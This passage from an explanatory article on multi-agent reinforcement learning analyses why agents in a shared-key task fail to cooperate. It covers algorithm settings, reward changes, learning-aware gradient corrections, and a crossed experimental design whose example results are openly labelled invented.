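Malenfant and Richards suspect that PPO's clipping prevents it from solving the task, but their comparison does not isolate clipping because MAPPO and PG also differed in several other settings. MAPPO trained its recurrent networks on chunks of 10 steps, although an episode can last 150. It also used λ = 0.95, while PG used λ = 1. The λ setting controls how much an update relies on later rewards rather than on the critic's estimates. An action's direct credit for a reward k steps later is multiplied by (γλ)ᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 40 steps, an action is directly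 credited with 9% of the collective reward under MAPPO and 67% under PG. Under MAPPO, the rest of the credit has to come from the critic's estimates.

The difference in λ cannot fully explain the results, because COMA also used λ = 1 and failed. A cleaner test would add clipping to PG and change nothing else.

Weng and Lee expected that methods with centralised critics might avoid the failures they saw with a fully shared network in the earlier 900-agent experiment. But in the shared-key experiment, MAPPO and COMA failed even with centralised critics, while the PG agents succeeded with one shared policy network.

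### Changes to the reward and the turn order

Further tests used PG agents with action history, the only ones that could solve the task.

| Change to the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A one-off bonus for dropping the key after opening the door | Joint success rose faster |
| A penalty for every step of holding the key after opening the door | Agents avoided the key |
| Small random rewards that faded during training | Much less joint success |
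| Reward for the agent's own door only | No joint success |
| Collective reward only | Some joint success, but much less than normal |

The last row is evidence against selfish incentives as the main cause. If the individual reward had been discouraging cooperation, removing it should have helped. Instead, the results got worse, probably because opening a door is a step towards joint success and the agents no longer got a reward for learning to do it.

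The bonus gave an immediate reward for dropping the key and sped up learning, which suggests that the agents had trouble learning the value of dropping it. But they still struggled, so this was probably not their only problem. The penalty backfired because it was too large. Malenfant and Richards describe it as 0.5 per step in one place and 1 in another, and even at 0.5, one step of the penalty cancels the reward for opening the door.

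In the normal task, the same agent always moves first within each step. When the first mover alternated between episodes, joint success fell sharply, and when the order was random, it almost disappeared. The fixed order may have helped the agents settle who takes the key when both are close to it, so part of PG's success may depend on that order.

### The learning-aware correction

The last intervention targets the partner's learning. It builds on LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary agent improves its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if its partner's parameters θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next learning step. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes the update as

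θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to each agent's parameters, and δ and η set the step sizes. The first added term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second favours behaviour that steers the partner's next update to benefit agent 1. LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, but *COLA* (2022) points out that this is wrong when both agents use LOLA.

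Malenfant and Richards derive their own correction as follows:

1. Split the agent's expected return into the reward for its own door and the collective part, J_c.
2. Once the agent's own door is open, J_c depends on a partner whose policy is still changing.
3. Take the derivative of J_c with respect to both agents' parameters, to capture how a change in one agent alters the effect of a change in the other.
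4. Divide by the average log probability of the partner's final action, which gives the term more weight when the partner is predictable.
5. Add the result to the ordinary policy gradient.

A simpler version, self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of the partner's, because both agents have the same optimal policy. It doesn't need access to the partner's parameters, but it does need information about which rewards are collective.

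The printed formula does not fully define an update. LOLA multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by a gradient, which gives one number per parameter. The correction multiplies the matrix by a single number, so the result is still a matrix and cannot be added to an ordinary gradient. The formula also divides by an average log probability, which is negative, so the division reverses the sign. The support for the correction therefore comes from the experiments.

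PG agents with action history trained for 26,000 episodes per copy of the environment. Plain PG, PG with a bonus for varied actions, and both corrected versions reached fairly high success. Both corrections made success less variable, and self-correction reduced the variability most. Two versions of LOLA reached similar median success but were less stable. When only one agent used self-correction, success was still steadier, but it came later and was lower.

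Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made the agents compete for the key, so the term does affect cooperation. Its correlation of 0.996 with joint success adds little evidence, because the term is calculated from the collective reward and is zero without it. The correction made cooperation more reliable, but plain PG learned to cooperate without it once it received its last action as an input.

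### Does the study isolate credit assignment?

Malenfant and Richards describe the task as a credit-assignment problem, which is plausible because an agent drops the key well before the collective reward arrives. But they never tested the effect of giving agents exact credit while leaving everything else unchanged. Action history adds information, the bonus for dropping the key changes the reward, and the correction responds to the partner's learning. They also did not freeze a competent partner or start the agents from a cooperative policy.

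The results fit at least one other explanation. Suppose 80% of drops early in training happen before the agent has opened its door, and each of these lowers its expected return by 0.3 because it becomes less likely to open the door. After the other 20%, the partner succeeds 10% of the time, which gives the agent a reward of 1.0. On average, a drop then lowers the agent's return by 0.22 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1). A network that does not yet distinguish drops made before opening the door from those made after will learn to keep the key.

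This resembles relative overgeneralisation, because many bad results outweigh a few good ones. However, there is no sharp boundary between relative overgeneralisation and credit assignment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes safe but poor joint behaviour partly to a reward that gives too little information about the joint action. An experiment can only test specific remedies, so it is safer to report which remedy worked than to rely on either label.

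The main experiments also have only two agents. With more agents, more of them have to use the key before the collective reward arrives, so the delay grows. Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four MAPPO agents to collect different types of berries on a larger grid. Over 7,000 episodes and ten seeds, the agents increasingly hoarded berries and almost stopped dropping them, while the training losses fell steadily. But each agent's reward depended on its own collection, so selfish incentives could explain the hoarding, and the result does not show how the shared-key task would scale.

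### What each cause predicts

The experimenter can diagnose another failing team in the same order: compare the rewards for helping and not helping, solve a single-agent version, supply any missing inputs, and count how often the cooperative act occurs. The table below shows what each intervention should do if only one cause is present.

| Intervention | Selfish reward | Missing information | Changing partners | Poor credit | Failed exploration |
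|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the whole reward | Helps | No change | No change | No change or worse | No change |
| Add the missing inputs | No change | Helps | May help | May help | No change |
| Freeze a competent partner | No change | No change | Helps | May help | May help |
| Give exact credit for the team's return | Helps | No change | Little change | Helps | No change |
| Start from a cooperative policy | Cooperation fades | The network cannot copy the policy | Fades unless the partner is frozen | May fade even with a frozen partner | Cooperation lasts |

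A competent frozen partner also reduces noise and always does its part, so an improvement is not enough to identify the cause. The experimenter needs to combine this intervention with others.

In the shared-key task, a scripted partner could take the key first in half the episodes and drop it after use. In the other half, it could wait for the key. The experimenter can calculate exact credit by comparing each drop with reruns in which the learner turns instead of dropping the key. Where reruns are impossible, the experimenter has to estimate credit. *Multi-Agent RL with Invisible Collaborators* (Qiao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents that depend on others they cannot coordinate with directly. The method masks features to estimate each agent's contribution, and it beat strong baselines across 18 tasks. But if an estimate fails to help, the problem may be the estimate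 itself.

### Cross the interventions

A crossed design tests every combination of interventions, so three interventions that are each on or off give eight cells. **The results below are invented** to show how to read such a design for the shared-key task. Each cell has 40 seeds. After training, every learner plays with the same scripted partner, and the table gives the share of learners that reliably drop the key after using it.

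| Start | Partner | Credit | Learners that share | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Learning | Original | 5% | This is the failure to explain |
| Ordinary | Learning | Exact | 10% | Exact credit alone has no clear effect |
| Ordinary | Frozen | Original | 15% | A competent partner alone has no clear effect |
| Ordinary | Frozen | Exact | 80% | The two together solve most of the problem |
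| Cooperative | Learning | Original | 30% | Most learners lose the cooperation they started with |
| Cooperative | Learning | Exact | 75% | Exact credit usually preserves it, although the partner is learning |
| Cooperative | Frozen | Original | 35% | Freezing the partner barely slows the loss |
| Cooperative | Frozen | Exact | 95% | Nearly every learner shares |

Exact credit raises the result by 65 points when the partner is frozen and competent, but by only 5 on its own. An experimenter who changed one thing at a time would see only the 5-point gain, alongside gains of 10 from a frozen partner and 25 from a cooperative start, and would probably conclude that exploration matters most and credit hardly at all.

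This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one intervention depends on another. Its size is the result with both interventions, minus the result with each one alone, plus the result with neither. For exact credit and a frozen partner with an ordinary start, this gives 80 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 60 points. It would be zero if the two effects added up. With 40 seeds per cell, the margin of error is about ±20 points, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance.

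The reason is that exact credit for a drop depends on whether the partner uses the key. The drop raises the team's return by 2.5 if the partner opens its door, but the correct credit is zero if the partner never does. A cooperative start also supplies a partner that uses the key, at least at first, so exact credit helps in those cells even while the partner is learning.

With a cooperative start, the interaction between exact credit and a frozen partner drops from 60 points to 15, too small to distinguish from zero with 40 seeds. Part of the drop could be a ceiling effect, because a result of 75% can rise by at most 25 points.

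Real experiments contain interactions too. In the shared-key task, the last action helped PG but not MAPPO, QMIX or COMA, so a test on MAPPO alone would have missed its benefit. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found another interaction in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Groups of only learning-aware agents got stuck in mutual defection, and ordinary learners tend to defect too, but cooperation emerged when the two kinds trained together in a mixed group.

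Several problems together can reduce performance more than any one of them alone even if they don't interact, because their separate effects add up. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) varied which agents were present, which tasks existed and what types the agents were. Performance fell most when all three changed at once, but this result alone doesn't prove that the changes interacted.

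The full design takes 320 training runs. An experimenter can use fewer by starting with all three interventions together. If the team still fails, even the combination is not enough, and the experimenter should go back to the task, the code and the architecture. If it succeeds, the experimenter then removes one intervention at a time. In the invented example, removing exact credit lowers performance by 60 points, unfreezing the partner lowers it by 20 and returning to an ordinary start lowers it by 15. This takes four cells plus the original failing team, and it shows that credit matters, which the single additions missed. It can still miss a cause when two interventions can substitute for each other, because removing either one then does little harm. The remaining three cells are worth running if every removal has only a small effect.
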